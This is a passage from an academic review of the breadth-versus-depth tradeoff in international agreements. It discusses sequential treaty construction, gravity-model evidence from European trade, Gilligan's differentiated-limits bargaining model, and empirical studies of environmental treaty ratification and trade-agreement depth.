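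This reverses the order recommended in Proposition 2. One model is about protecting existing members from the newcomers' votes, and the other is about getting the newcomers to reform. Founders would need to know which problem is more serious. If outsiders are already moving towards deeper cooperation for their own reasons, keeping them out does little harm. If they will change only under the pressure and help that come with membership, the founders could wait indefinitely, because keeping them out prevents the change the founders are waiting for.

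The same 1998 paper treats security as the field least suited to sequential construction. The strategy needs a founding group that can gain from cooperation before others join. This is often possible in trade, where a few states can profit from lowering tariffs among themselves even if no other state does. In arms control, the states least willing to accept limits are usually the ones whose weapons worry the others most. If the committed states cut their forces without those rivals, they become relatively weaker and may be worse off than with no agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty would have made little sense as a pact between Britain and the United States that left Japan free to build warships.

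Waiting is also more dangerous in this field. In the tariff example, the founders lose only some extra benefits during the ten years before the others join. In an arms race, ten years may be long enough for an excluded state to gain a lead that admitting it later cannot undo. A rival that sees a group of states organising without it may also become less willing to cooperate, which would move its ideal point further from the founders'.

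Defensive alliances don't have this problem, because their members protect one another against outsiders and can benefit without the outsiders' consent. NATO, for example, has grown from 12 members to 32. The problem is greatest for agreements in which each state limits its own strength on condition that its rivals do the same.

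## The first tests: European trade and twenty environmental treaties

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* first looked for evidence in trade within the European Community, which began with six members in 1958. Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Greece in 1981, and Spain and Portugal in 1986. If enlargement had made cooperation shallower, trade among the members should have weakened. The second test compared twenty environmental treaties, seven of which had started small and grown.

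### Trade inside the European Community

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom estimated the Community's depth with a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from their size, distance and similar factors. They followed a method that Bayoumi and Eichengreen (1997), in *Is Regionalism Simply a Diversion?*, had applied to European trade. In simplified form, the usual equation is

log T = a + b₁ log(Y₁Y₂) + b₂ log(P₁P₂) + b₃ log D + cM

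Here T is the trade between two countries, Y₁ and Y₂ are their national incomes, P₁ and P₂ their populations, and D the distance between them. M equals 1 if both belong to the agreement and 0 otherwise, so c measures how much more members trade than the other factors predict.

In this equation, c may include trade that results from other causes, such as a shared language or old business ties between France and Belgium. Bayoumi and Eichengreen therefore studied changes from one three-year period to the next. This removes the effect of distance and every other constant influence, so c measures extra growth in trade. For the six founders it was only 0.02 in 1956–58. In 1959–61 it was 0.11, meaning their trade had grown about 12 percent more than predicted since the previous period. By 1968–70 the extra growth since the founding added up to about 65 percent.

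The 1998 paper used data on 21 industrial countries from 1953 to 1992, with separate regressions for 1958–73, 1972–83 and 1980–92. It found that cooperation within the Community deepened in all but four of 34 years, though more slowly after the first enlargement. This is evidence against the fear that every new member reduces cooperation.

The slowdown fits the theory, since newcomers should be more reluctant than founders. But Bayoumi and Eichengreen's figures suggest that it began before enlargement. Among the original six, c fell from 0.13 in 1966–68 to 0.05 in 1969–71 and then stayed close to zero, so the six kept their earlier gains but added little to them. Trade between the six and the three newcomers grew rapidly instead, exceeding the prediction by 5 to 6 percent a year from 1972 to 1980.

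That pattern looks like newcomers catching up with terms the founders had already reached. An estimate that averages over all members would show this as deepening, even if the treaty level had not changed.

Trade is an uncertain guide to depth for other reasons too. Britain and six other countries formed the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) as a looser alternative to the Community. Between 1956 and 1973, trade within EFTA grew 2.3 percent a year faster than predicted, compared with 3.2 percent among the Community's six members. Yet only the Community's members had accepted a common external tariff and common institutions with real powers.

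Some of the Community's extra trade also came at the expense of outsiders. In the years after its founding, its trade with the EFTA countries fell about 17 percent below what was predicted. Bayoumi and Eichengreen calculated that in the early 1960s, lost trade with other industrial countries offset around half the gain in trade among the six members. Diverting trade from outsiders changes what members do, so it counts towards depth, but it is a poor sign of how much they gained from cooperating.

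Greece's trade with the Community began to grow unusually fast in 1975–77, several years before Greece joined. Its trade with the rest of the world grew even faster, as Greece was opening its economy generally. This is the pattern to expect from sequential construction, since in the model a state enters once its preferences have moved far enough. But it is also a problem for the test, because it means that some of the change in a new member's trade is a cause of its admission and not a result.

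### The Community that nobody built

The gravity model would not test the main claim of the 1998 argument even if it measured the Community's depth perfectly, because it compares members' trade with the trade expected of similar countries outside the agreement. Testing that claim requires comparing the Community of nine that grew from six with a hypothetical Community that had nine members from the start.

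Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, which draws on the same research, imagines that France and Germany had included Britain from the beginning, under terms weak enough that Britain did not feel threatened. How long would British preferences have taken to change, and how much more slowly would the Community have developed? Downs clearly thought the delay would have been harmful, but the trade data cannot be used to test this because the Community did not begin that way.

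Steady deepening is also not evidence for one strategy over the other, because it comes from converging preferences, which deepen an inclusive agreement too, as in the example with 31 states. A Community that had started with nine members might therefore also have deepened in most years. The two strategies should differ in how fast the agreement deepens and how deep it ends up, but a single case cannot show that difference.

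EFTA cannot substitute for the missing case because it did not include the six and consisted largely of states that did not share their aims.

### Thirteen inclusive treaties and seven sequential ones

The second test does compare the two strategies. Of the twenty environmental treaties, thirteen were inclusive and seven were sequential. On a five-point scale of depth, the inclusive treaties averaged 1.62 and the sequential ones 3.43. The sequential treaties began with an average of 23 members, but by the late 1990s they averaged 94, compared with 82 for the inclusive treaties.

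The membership figures matter because a few like-minded countries can usually reach deeper agreements than a hundred countries can. If the seven had stayed small, their greater depth would have been no surprise. Instead they had become at least as broad as the others on average, which should be possible according to the theory.

Downs describes how the researchers scored depth. They started with fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. For each, they used the situation at signing to represent what would have happened without the agreement, read published accounts of what members had done since, and scored the change. Seven sequential agreements in that pool had increased their membership by 308 percent on average. Growth from 23 members to 94 is almost exactly the same increase, so these are very probably the same seven.

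The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer illustrates the scoring, though it may not have been one of the twenty treaties. A researcher would compare the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals that members produced and used in 1987, when governments signed the protocol, with the much smaller amounts of later years. Because the fall was large, the protocol would receive a high score.

But the score does not depend on what caused the fall. Downs himself says that American chemical firms developed substitutes as evidence of the danger mounted, which gave them a reason to lobby for the protocol. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a later study, puts more weight on the opposite sequence, in which the protocol's restrictions pushed firms to develop substitutes and some former opponents then pressed for stricter rules. Both accounts may be partly right. If Downs's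 is correct, much of the change would have happened without the treaty, which was therefore shallower than its score suggests.

The treaties were harder to classify than to score, because whether one counts as inclusive depends on how many members its designers eventually hoped to have, and designers seldom record this. In Downs's version of the comparison, the researchers inferred the strategy from a treaty's design at signing. They identified 14 agreements that had nearly universal membership and undemanding first commitments, required near-unanimity for decisions, and dealt with violations by negotiation instead of penalties.

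The comparison is less fair than it first appears, because one of the four features is a soft beginning, so the researchers chose the 14 agreements partly for their shallow start. The result was not inevitable, since the scores reflect later behaviour and commitments are meant to grow after a soft beginning. Yet nearly a third of the 14 seemed to have achieved nothing. The finding does apply to agreements that are broad, soft and unenforced, but it is weaker evidence about a broad agreement with firm targets, which states might also have tried.

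### How much weight twenty treaties can bear

The gap in depth is too large for one or two mistakes to explain. The averages imply total scores of 24 for the seven sequential treaties and 21 for the 13 inclusive ones. Even if one of the seven scored the maximum of 5, dropping it would leave the other six with an average of about 3.2.

If the researchers had consistently scored sequential treaties one point too high and inclusive treaties one point too low, however, correcting that bias would erase the gap. They were testing their own theory and scoring treaties from published descriptions of varying quality, so their expectations could have influenced a choice between a 2 and a 3 even if they acted in good faith. The usual safeguard is to have someone who doesn't know the hypothesis repeat the scoring, but the paper does not list the treaties, so outsiders cannot check the scores or the classification.

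The 1998 paper controlled for a treaty's age, because an older treaty has had more time to change its members' behaviour. Downs reports that the difference in depth also remained statistically significant after a control for size. With just seven sequential cases, though, the data can support only a few such adjustments.

Enforcement is the most obvious alternative explanation. The seven sequential agreements had much stronger enforcement than the 14 comparison agreements, and across all fifty agreements the correlation between enforcement and depth was 0.74. Perhaps the seven were deep because they had effective penalties, and starting small contributed nothing. Downs would probably reply that starting small makes strong enforcement possible, because states get penalties adopted by leaving out those that object. On that view, starting small produces depth partly through enforcement, and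 controlling for enforcement would hide part of the effect. Testing these explanations against each other would require treaties that started small with weak enforcement or started large with strong enforcement, but Downs found that states rarely write deep agreements without enforcement provisions.

The problems that the treaties address may also differ. Mitchell argues in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that comparing the effectiveness of treaties accurately requires close attention to these problems. This matters especially here because the theory predicts that states will start small only where a small group can gain by acting alone.

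Downs's examples show that the value of a treaty without some major states depends on the problem. The treaty banning land mines was worth having without Russia, China or India, since mines were a serious problem in many of the countries ready to sign, such as Cambodia and Angola. A ban on research into missile defence that covered only developing countries would have achieved almost nothing. If governments choose sequential construction mainly for problems like land mines, the seven treaties may be deep because their problems were easier. Governments facing a problem like missile defence could then use the same strategy and gain much less from it.

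A treaty that began small and never grew might not appear in the comparison. The International Labour Organization's 1993 convention on preventing major industrial accidents is open to new members, but it had stayed at 18 parties for a decade when *Using Trade Provisions* examined it. A researcher looking back could easily classify a treaty like that as a small club, even if its founders had hoped for many more members. If growth helps to identify the sequential cases, the finding that sequential treaties grow partly follows from how they were selected, and their average of 94 members is weak evidence of a new treaty's chances of growing.

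The growing number of states is a further complication. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 185 in 1998. A treaty with 23 founders in the late 1940s might have included a large share of the governments that could have joined, and much of its later growth would have come from newly independent countries whose entry no one had deliberately delayed. Without the case list, we cannot tell how many of the seven fit that description.

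Even if the comparison is sound, it does not test whether the two-thirds rule preserves early depth, as it does in the model. The natural test is whether treaties with stricter voting rules lost less depth as they grew, but that requires several scores for each treaty over time, and the comparison has only one. Dividing the seven cases by voting rule would also leave only three or four in each group.

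Downs acknowledged that this evidence was early and recommended "a healthy dose of skepticism" towards the data on the fifty agreements. Nobody appears to have since published a study that replicates the comparison or recodes the twenty treaties. Later researchers have used much larger samples, but mostly to study other questions. *Using Trade Provisions*, which covers 647 environmental agreements and cites the 1998 argument, finds that agreements with more restrictions on trade go on to gain more amendments and more new members. It uses these measures because changes in behaviour are hard to trace to a treaty, but an amendment does not always make a treaty deeper.

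Its results do suggest another way for a treaty to become both broad and deep. The Montreal Protocol barred members from importing ozone-depleting substances from countries outside it. This made staying out expensive for any country that relied on selling them, although some researchers doubt that it brought in many members. Outsiders in the 1998 model join because they have come to want deeper cooperation, whereas under a trade ban they may join to avoid losing trade. Counting members would not distinguish between these two reasons.

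## What changes when members may accept different commitments

A reluctant entrant threatens the founders in the 1998 model because one treaty level binds every member, which Gilligan calls the identical-policy assumption.

To show what happens when members may accept different commitments, he imagines three states that pollute the same body of water. States 1 and 2 want it clean, and state 3 cares much less. If the first two can agree on low limits for themselves, admitting state 3 gives them no reason to pollute more. State 3 dislikes cutting its own pollution but benefits when its neighbours cut theirs. All three can gain from a treaty that sets strict limits for states 1 and 2 and a lax one for state 3, provided the lax limit is still below what state 3 emits now.

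Separate limits also change how newcomers would vote. They would not want to relax the founders' terms, and might even vote to tighten them.

### A separate offer for each state

Gilligan turned this idea into a bargaining game. Each state i chooses how much to pollute, x_i. It has an ideal amount for itself, z_i, and would like every other state to emit nothing. Its utility is

U_i = −(x_i − z_i)² − Σ_{j≠i} x_j²

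The first term is a state's loss from departing from its own ideal level of emissions, and the second is the harm it suffers from other states' pollution. Without a treaty, each state emits its ideal amount whatever the others do, although all of them could gain by cutting emissions together.

A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that names the states it invites and sets a separate emissions limit for each. The treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. If even one refuses, all states go on polluting as before for that period, and bargaining starts again with another randomly chosen proposer. Uninvited states may emit as much as they like.

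Once the treaty is in force, the states play a repeated game that enforces it. A member can cheat for one period, after which the other members return to their old emissions for a fixed number of periods before cooperation resumes. This punishment also hurts the members who impose it, because they cannot aim pollution at a single country. With tariffs, a government can punish one country by charging a higher rate on its goods. Gilligan therefore considers pollution the harder case and expects his result to hold for trade, though he did not model trade.

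The proposer must make signing at least as good for each invited state as refusing and waiting for the next proposal (the participation constraint). It must also make keeping to the state's limit at least as good as cheating and being punished (the compliance constraint). The proposer gives each state just enough to meet whichever constraint is tighter and keeps the rest of the gain.

The proposer loses nothing by inviting a reluctant state, because it can always offer that state a limit equal to what the state already emits. The proposer therefore invites every state, and all of them sign in the first round.

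### Five states, one of them twice as dirty

In Gilligan's main example, states 1 to 4 each want to emit 1 unit and state 5 wants to emit 2. They would emit 6 units in total without a treaty. Each state is equally likely to be chosen as proposer and values the next period at 98 percent of the present one. State 1 is chosen first.

He compares a treaty among all five states with one in which the first four have committed to leaving state 5 out. He has to impose that commitment because state 1 would never choose it. His printed limits mistakenly omit the "1 +" that appears in the denominators of his formulas, so the table gives both the printed figures and figures recalculated with the missing term.

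| Emissions | All five in, as printed | State 5 out, as printed | All five in, recalculated | State 5 out, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (proposer) | 0.514 | 0.465 | 0.340 | 0.317 |
| States 2 to 4, each | 0.11 | 0.333 | 0.073 | 0.228 |
| State 5 | 1.34 | 2 | 0.885 | 2 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 | 1.44 | 3.00 |

The pattern is the same either way. On the recalculated figures, states 2 to 4 cut their pollution by 77 percent when state 5 is out and by 93 percent when it is in. State 5 cuts by more than half. Only the proposer pollutes slightly more in the larger treaty, using part of its gain to do so. Gilligan's general result covers only members other than the proposer, but the first four states together still emit less in the larger treaty than in the smaller one, 0.56 units instead of 1.00.

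State 5 gets the easiest terms because it would lose the least without a treaty. Its loss would be 4, while each of the others would lose 7, mainly because of state 5's pollution, so they are willing to accept a worse deal. The limits that would minimise the five states' combined losses are 0.2 for each of the first four and 0.4 for state 5. The treaty requires much more of states 2 to 4 than these limits would, and much less of state 5.

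### Why a reluctant member lets the others go deeper

State 5's first cuts harm it little and help the others a lot. If it reduces its emissions from 2 to 1.9, its own loss rises by 0.01 and everyone else's falls by 0.39.

In the four-state treaty, the proposer gave states 2 to 4 only enough to get them to sign. If state 5 then joins and pollutes less, the same terms give them more than they need to sign, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts. A deeper cut by state 2 also benefits states 3 and 4, so the proposer can ask more of them too. The process stops when further cuts would cost too much for the benefit they bring.

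This explanation treats what states 2 to 4 demand for signing as fixed. In the example, they demand more when state 5 takes part in the negotiations, because any treaty they might reach later would also be better, but their limits still fall. They insist on a loss no greater than 1.77, compared with 4.80 in the treaty of four.

### What happens under a common limit

Suppose instead that the members had to share one limit. The first four states by themselves would choose a limit of 0.25 units each. If state 5 had to observe the limit too, they would prefer 0.20, because tightening it would also restrain the biggest polluter. Whether state 5 would accept depends on how much it wants to pollute. The next table assumes that state 5's only alternative is no treaty.

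| Amount state 5 wants to emit | Common limits it would accept | What the first four can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Anything up to 0.80 | Include it and tighten the limit from 0.25 to 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 0.28 to 0.60 | Include it only by relaxing the limit from 0.25 to 0.28 |
| 3 | None | Leave it out |

The second row shows the familiar tradeoff between breadth and depth, and in the third only a narrow treaty is possible. The problem in the third row is easy to solve if each state can have its own limit. If states 1 to 4 each cut to 0.5 and state 5 cuts from 3 to 2, state 5's loss falls from 4 to 2 and each other state's loss falls from 12 to 5.

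The first row shows that a common rule does not always force a choice between breadth and depth. A new member brings its own pollution under control, but its preferences also influence the rule, and the first effect can outweigh the second. Breadth and depth conflict only if all members must adopt the same policy and the newcomer is reluctant enough to shift the rule towards its own preferences.

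### The state that would rather stay out

State 5 would do better still if the other four made a treaty without it. Its loss would be 0.26 outside the treaty and 1.38 inside. The gap is smaller on the printed figures, 0.55 outside and 0.74 inside, but state 5 still prefers to stay out.

An invited state signs because the game requires every invited state to accept, and if one refuses, nobody cuts anything that period. It therefore cannot benefit from the others' cuts while making none itself. The game rules out this kind of free riding by assumption. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation and notes that real treaties usually take effect once a substantial number of states, but not all, have ratified.

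The assumption matters because the other four states have good reason to go ahead without state 5. Their losses would be between 4.6 and 4.8 under a treaty of four, compared with 7 under no treaty. A warning that there will be no treaty unless state 5 joins is therefore hard to believe, and state 5 may decide to wait outside.

Differentiated commitments still help in that situation, but they achieve less. Suppose the other four states keep their limits from the five-state treaty if state 5 joins, and fall back on the treaty of four if it does not. State 5 would then join only if its limit were at least 1.65, a cut of about 18 percent instead of 56. The others would still be better off than in the treaty of four. But each of them might also see a gain in staying out, and separate limits alone cannot remove that incentive for all five at once. The treaty would also need either payments to members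 or a penalty for outsiders, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

### One level of effort for everyone

Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, reached the opposite conclusion with a model that keeps a uniform rule. A dominant state decides which others to include in providing a public good, which nobody can be prevented from enjoying, and how much effort to ask of them. Every member must make the same effort, though a large state's effort produces more of the good. The states differ only in size and value the good equally, so none is reluctant in the sense of the 1998 model.

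A member that skips its contribution saves the effort and still benefits from what the others provide. Production then stops for several periods as punishment. A small state gives up very little by skipping, because its contribution hardly affects the total. Small states are therefore the most tempted to cheat, and more so as the required effort rises. If the dominant state demands more, it loses its smallest partners first.

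The dominant state also has to make its threat believable. Stopping production hurts it too. When a very small partner cheats, the dominant state may prefer to carry on without that partner. Members that foresee this have no reason to contribute.

Stone and colleagues analyze three groups of five possible partners, each group with the same combined size. In one group, the largest state has a size of 0.85 and the smallest 0.02. Leaving out the smallest state lets the dominant state raise the effort it demands from 13.89 to 14.98, but its own payoff rises only from 7.955 to 7.958. In another group, where the smallest state has a size of 0.12, the best level of effort rises with every partner added, from 10.45 with the two largest to 14.88 with all five. So breadth and depth need not conflict under a uniform rule in this model either.

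In simulations of thousands of such groups, stronger leaders formed narrower and deeper agreements. When most potential partners were small, a leader of size 0.65 asked for an average effort of 1.80 from partners with a combined size of 0.88, while a leader of size 1 asked for 2.86 from partners with a combined size of 0.64.

In a footnote, Stone and colleagues concede Gilligan's main point that if the dominant state could set a separate quota for each country, its best agreement would include them all. They set this case aside as unrealistic because real agreements do leave states out. Those omissions are a reason to doubt that negotiators can tailor quotas freely, but they do not refute the claim that tailored quotas would remove the tradeoff.

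The two sides also disagree about what counts as the same policy. Gilligan points out that the Montreal Protocol left the United States, Japan and Canada with different levels of ozone-depleting chemicals. But equal percentage cuts also leave countries at different levels if they started at different levels, and Stone and colleagues treat both these cuts and outright bans as uniform policies. Their definition is more useful here because what matters is whether negotiators can ease the terms for one state without easing them for the rest.

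The Montreal Protocol's breadth is also open to interpretation. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, a small share of the world's governments that accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. Gilligan can call it broad because it covered most of that consumption, while someone counting countries could call it a small agreement that later grew.

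Stone and colleagues argue that governments nearly always negotiate over general formulas. Contributions to the United Nations roughly follow the size of each member's economy, and fisheries agreements often shrink every fleet by the same proportion. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set national targets, but governments still argued largely about general rules, such as which countries could use a base year other than 1990 and how much credit to give for forests.

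### What tailored terms cost

If separate terms can bring everyone in, why do governments so often use uniform ones? Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point to the cost of negotiating. In their model, a founder pays other states to join. A single offer to everyone has to be large enough for the state that requires the most, so all the others receive more than they needed. Separate deals avoid this overpayment, but the founder has to negotiate and maintain each one.

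For example, suppose five states would join for payments of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and each agreement costs 4 to negotiate and run.

| Founder's approach | Payments | Negotiating costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer of 10 to all five | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| Five separate deals | 21 | 20 | 41 |
| One offer of 3 to the first three states, separate deals with the other two | 24 | 12 | 36 |

In this case, a single offer involves 29 in unnecessary payments, which Thompson and Verdier call the member surplus. The cheapest approach is to offer standard terms to the members that are easy to bring in and special deals to the difficult ones. But the fifth state still costs 14 to bring in, so a founder that values its membership at less than 14 will leave it out. Tailored terms therefore reduce exclusion but don't end it. Under the model, exclusion should be greatest where both negotiating costs and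 the member surplus are high.

Thompson and Verdier find this pattern in several fields. Treaties protecting foreign investment follow a familiar template and are easy to conclude, so governments had signed more than 2,700, nearly all between two countries, and 176 countries had at least one. Climate negotiations are far more complicated. The Kyoto Protocol combined a common treaty with separate national targets, and only 38 countries accepted binding targets. These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, because Thompson and Verdier chose the four fields and judged themselves whether the costs in each were high or low.

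Kyoto also shows that a special deal can meet a country's participation constraint in the bargaining game without meeting its compliance constraint. To bring in Japan, Canada and Russia, the other parties let them count extra carbon absorbed by forests and land towards their targets, and all three ratified. But Canada later found its target too costly and withdrew in 2011 (Harstad 2024, *On International Cooperation*).

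The five-state example assumes that everyone knows how much each state wants to pollute. If the proposer did not know, state 2 could claim to be as reluctant as state 5 and ask for a limit of 0.885 instead of 0.073. If the other limits stayed the same, this would remove nearly half of state 2's loss. Every state would have the same incentive to exaggerate. Thompson and Verdier argue that a founder who lacks this information does best to make one uniform offer and accept that the states that would need the most generous terms will stay out.

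Governments can also change their circumstances to get better terms. In Harstad's example, a country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so negotiators give it a tighter limit. Governments that expect this will invest less before the talks begin. Tying limits to income or population would make such manoeuvres harder, but it would also leave negotiators less room to win over a particular holdout.

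### "Narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow"

Economists who study environmental treaties often describe a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" agreements, which VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* traces to the economist Scott Barrett in 1994. In many of their models the countries are identical and the problem is free riding, so giving each country its own limit would not solve it. In one of Harstad's examples, each member gives the other members' interests a fraction w of the weight it gives its own, and a country prefers membership to free riding as long as there are no more than 1 + 2/w members. If w is 1, the treaty can hold three countries, and if w is 0.1, it can hold 21. Each member's contribution is proportional to w(m − 1), where m is the number of members. This equals 2 in both cases, so each member of the less demanding treaty contributes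 just as much, unless there are too few countries to fill it. Finus and Maus, in *Modesty may pay!*, had already shown that modest targets can make a treaty more successful by raising participation. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements Under Partial Cooperation*, found that loose agreements produce more welfare than tight ones, although they end sooner. But the advantage of modest treaties disappears in one version of the model in *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (2020), where governments join first and then appoint the officials who set emissions. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, proved that states that care enough about the future can sustain an efficient treaty with every country in it, in which case they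 need not choose between breadth and depth.

### Must the rule be the same for everyone?

Readers can test any proposed agreement by asking whether it would still be worth having if one member had an easier limit than the rest.

For most pollution, a reluctant state that cuts its emissions by a fifth does some good even if its neighbours cut theirs by half. Founders who exclude that state because it will not accept their own limit lose that cut and gain nothing in return. Harstad makes the same point about a group of eager countries and a group of reluctant ones. There may be no need to choose between a strict treaty for the eager group and a weak one for both, because each group can contribute what it is willing to.

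Members cannot accept different commitments when the agreement consists of a single shared policy. Countries that share a currency have one money supply, so they cannot each choose how fast it grows. The European Community's common external tariff also required its members to charge the same rates. Some of them had to raise their duties on frozen chicken to match it, and the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War. Gilligan also includes agreements whose value comes from everyone doing the same thing, such as a shared technical standard. In these cases, a reluctant member can hold back the rest, and the 1998 argument for admitting it later still applies.

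The difficult cases lie in between. A rule could in principle vary between members, but a looser limit for one could undo the others' efforts, for instance if polluting factories moved there. A limit on the computing power developers may use to train an AI system could raise the same problem. Whether different limits are workable then depends on how much activity would move and whether the other members could stop it, perhaps by refusing to buy what the lightly regulated member produces.

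In other cases, members share one rule only because it was easier to negotiate or because nobody could tell which states were exaggerating how hard it would be to comply. Founders can choose whether to keep such a rule, weighing the drawbacks of changing it against those of leaving states out. A standard treaty with a few side agreements may be better than either excluding the reluctant states or weakening the terms for everyone.

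Gilligan's argument also implies that agreements holding every member to a single policy should have fewer members than agreements that let commitments differ. Researchers can check this prediction against real treaties.

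## Whether demanding treaties attract fewer members

Most researchers who compare real treaties have started with a simpler question than Gilligan's, which is whether treaties that demand more have fewer members. This is a static test, because it compares treaties as they stand and ignores how each one grew. If strict treaties do have fewer members, that supports the 1998 argument's premise that committed states must give up some depth to bring in reluctant states early, but not its conclusion that large agreements end up deeper if they begin small. To test the conclusion, a researcher needs to compare the depth of agreements that are now about equally large, some of which began small.

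The 1998 comparison of twenty environmental treaties was an attempt to do this with very few cases. Later researchers have used samples ten to thirty times as large, but mostly for tests that don't track change over time.

### Ratifications of 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006. The counts ranged from 1 to 180. They chose treaties open to every country so that each treaty had the same pool of possible members. They then recorded each treaty's features from its text. They expected numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement to discourage countries from ratifying, and expected dispute settlement, financial or technical help and a secretariat to encourage them.

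The model first estimates how many ratifications a treaty would have with none of these features, in proportion to the years it has been open. It then multiplies that number by a factor for each feature the treaty has. The factor for numerical targets is 0.70, so a treaty that would otherwise have 50 members would have 35 if it set targets. If it also had a procedure for settling disputes, which has a factor of 1.29, it would have about 45.

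The table shows the main results. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence intervals implied by the published standard errors.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Help for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
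| Help for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |

The result for targets supports the static tradeoff, although the true difference could be anything from trivial to a halving of membership. The intervals in the next two rows allow for a loss of about a fifth of the members, so they are too wide to establish Bernauer and colleagues' conclusion that monitoring and enforcement do not keep countries away. The secretariat result surprised the researchers, who suggest that treaties with their own secretariats may have more ambitious agendas. If so, the result is further evidence of a tradeoff, but it disappeared when they analysed only the 143 main treaties, without protocols.

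The type of problem mattered at least as much as the targets did. Consistent with free riding, treaties on internationally shared resources had 45 percent fewer ratifications than treaties on domestic ones, such as a country's own wildlife habitats.

The 648 percent increase can only describe treaties that would otherwise have had very few members, since it would take a treaty with 50 members to 374, far more than the number of countries in the world. The sample includes some such treaties, among them a European convention on the transport of live animals, which had little to offer most countries outside Europe. Negotiators usually promise help to developing countries when they want those countries to join, so part of the difference probably reflects how many members the negotiators were seeking.

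Some of the effect may still be real. The Montreal Protocol has numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement and a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, that helps poorer members phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. By the study's count, 164 countries had ratified it, compared with 59 for the Convention on the High Seas, which had none of these features. Help also made more difference to ratification among the poorest countries, which is what we would expect if money and technology attracted them. But treaties written with poor countries in mind would produce the same pattern.

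Bernauer and colleagues also tested whether countries prefer treaties that require unanimity, which protects reluctant states from being outvoted. Treaties with a unanimity rule did not have significantly more ratifications, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. This is slight evidence against the idea that founders must offer reluctant states a veto to get them to join, at least in environmental treaties.

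### What the count of ratifications misses

The researchers recorded each feature as present or absent. They had tried finer scales, but these did not fit most of the treaties and made the coding less reliable. As a result, a target that a country would have met anyway has the same code as one that forces it to close an industry, although only the second is deep by the 1996 definition.

Many enforcement clauses may also be little more than nominal, as Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge. Penalties will not deter a government from joining a treaty if it does not expect them to be imposed. The finding therefore applies to the kind of enforcement that environmental treaties usually contain, and does not show how states would respond to penalties heavy enough to sustain a deep agreement.

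Coding each treaty as a whole also hides differences between its members. Kyoto is coded as having numerical targets, although most of the countries that ratified it accepted no binding target of their own. By the study's count, 109 countries had ratified it, compared with the 64 that the model predicted. Because the treaty demanded little of most of them, the high number is weak evidence that states will accept demanding terms. It fits better with Gilligan's view that a treaty can be strict for some members and still have many members.

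The largest gap in the data concerns treaties that negotiators softened or abandoned. Suppose negotiators draft twenty treaties with numerical targets. In ten of them, the targets would deter no countries from joining, and in the other ten they would deter half the potential members. If the negotiators remove the targets from the second ten, all twenty treaties will have full membership. A researcher who compares the finished texts will conclude that targets don't affect membership, although the negotiators removed them from ten treaties to avoid losing members.

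Bernauer and colleagues accept that they have probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter countries. They argue that the bias cannot be severe, because if negotiators had tailored every treaty to suit nearly everyone, all treaties would have similar numbers of members. This argument rules out perfect tailoring, but membership could still vary widely if negotiators softened only some of their drafts. The researchers also found similar results for large and small countries, rich and poor ones, and democracies and autocracies. That makes it less likely that powerful states simply got the treaties they wanted, but it does not show how many strict drafts failed.

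States seem to bargain harder over commitments that will bind them for longer. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff 2015) examined a random sample of agreements on various subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. If states also bargain harder over deeper commitments, talks on deep agreements will fail more often, and comparisons of finished treaties, which leave out those failures, will understate the tradeoff between depth and membership.

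Bearce and colleagues also found in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that agreements with more founding members were deeper on paper, the opposite of what the static tradeoff predicts. However, the comparison includes only agreements that states managed to conclude. States may also put more work into the text of a large agreement because more depends on it.

### Regional organisations and trade agreements

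Experts' judgements can capture more of an organisation's depth than its legal text does. Slapin and Gray (2014), in *Depth, ambition and width in regional economic organizations*, used a survey of experts and found no relationship between an organisation's number of members and its depth of cooperation. Larger organisations did have more ambitious goals and dealt with a wider range of subjects. Slapin and Gray suggest that this may help explain why people believe in a tradeoff between breadth and depth, since a large organisation that promises more than a small one but achieves about the same will look more disappointing.

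Their result is some evidence against a simple tradeoff, but it is consistent with the 1998 argument. An organisation that began with six committed members and now has twenty counts as large in this comparison. If sequential construction works, some large organisations will be deep because they grew from a small, committed group, while others will be shallow because they started with everyone. A mix of the two could show no overall relationship between size and depth. Telling them apart would require data on each organisation's founding size as well as its current size.

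In *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) examined 587 preferential trade agreements, which lower barriers among their members without extending the same terms to everyone else. They measured depth by counting how many of 48 provisions each agreement contained, on subjects such as services, investment and patents. They wrote that, in contrast to Slapin and Gray's findings, depth did not increase with the number of members. The two studies are hard to compare directly, because counting provisions partly measures the range of subjects an agreement covers. In addition, 358 of the 587 agreements had only two parties, whereas regional organisations usually have more.

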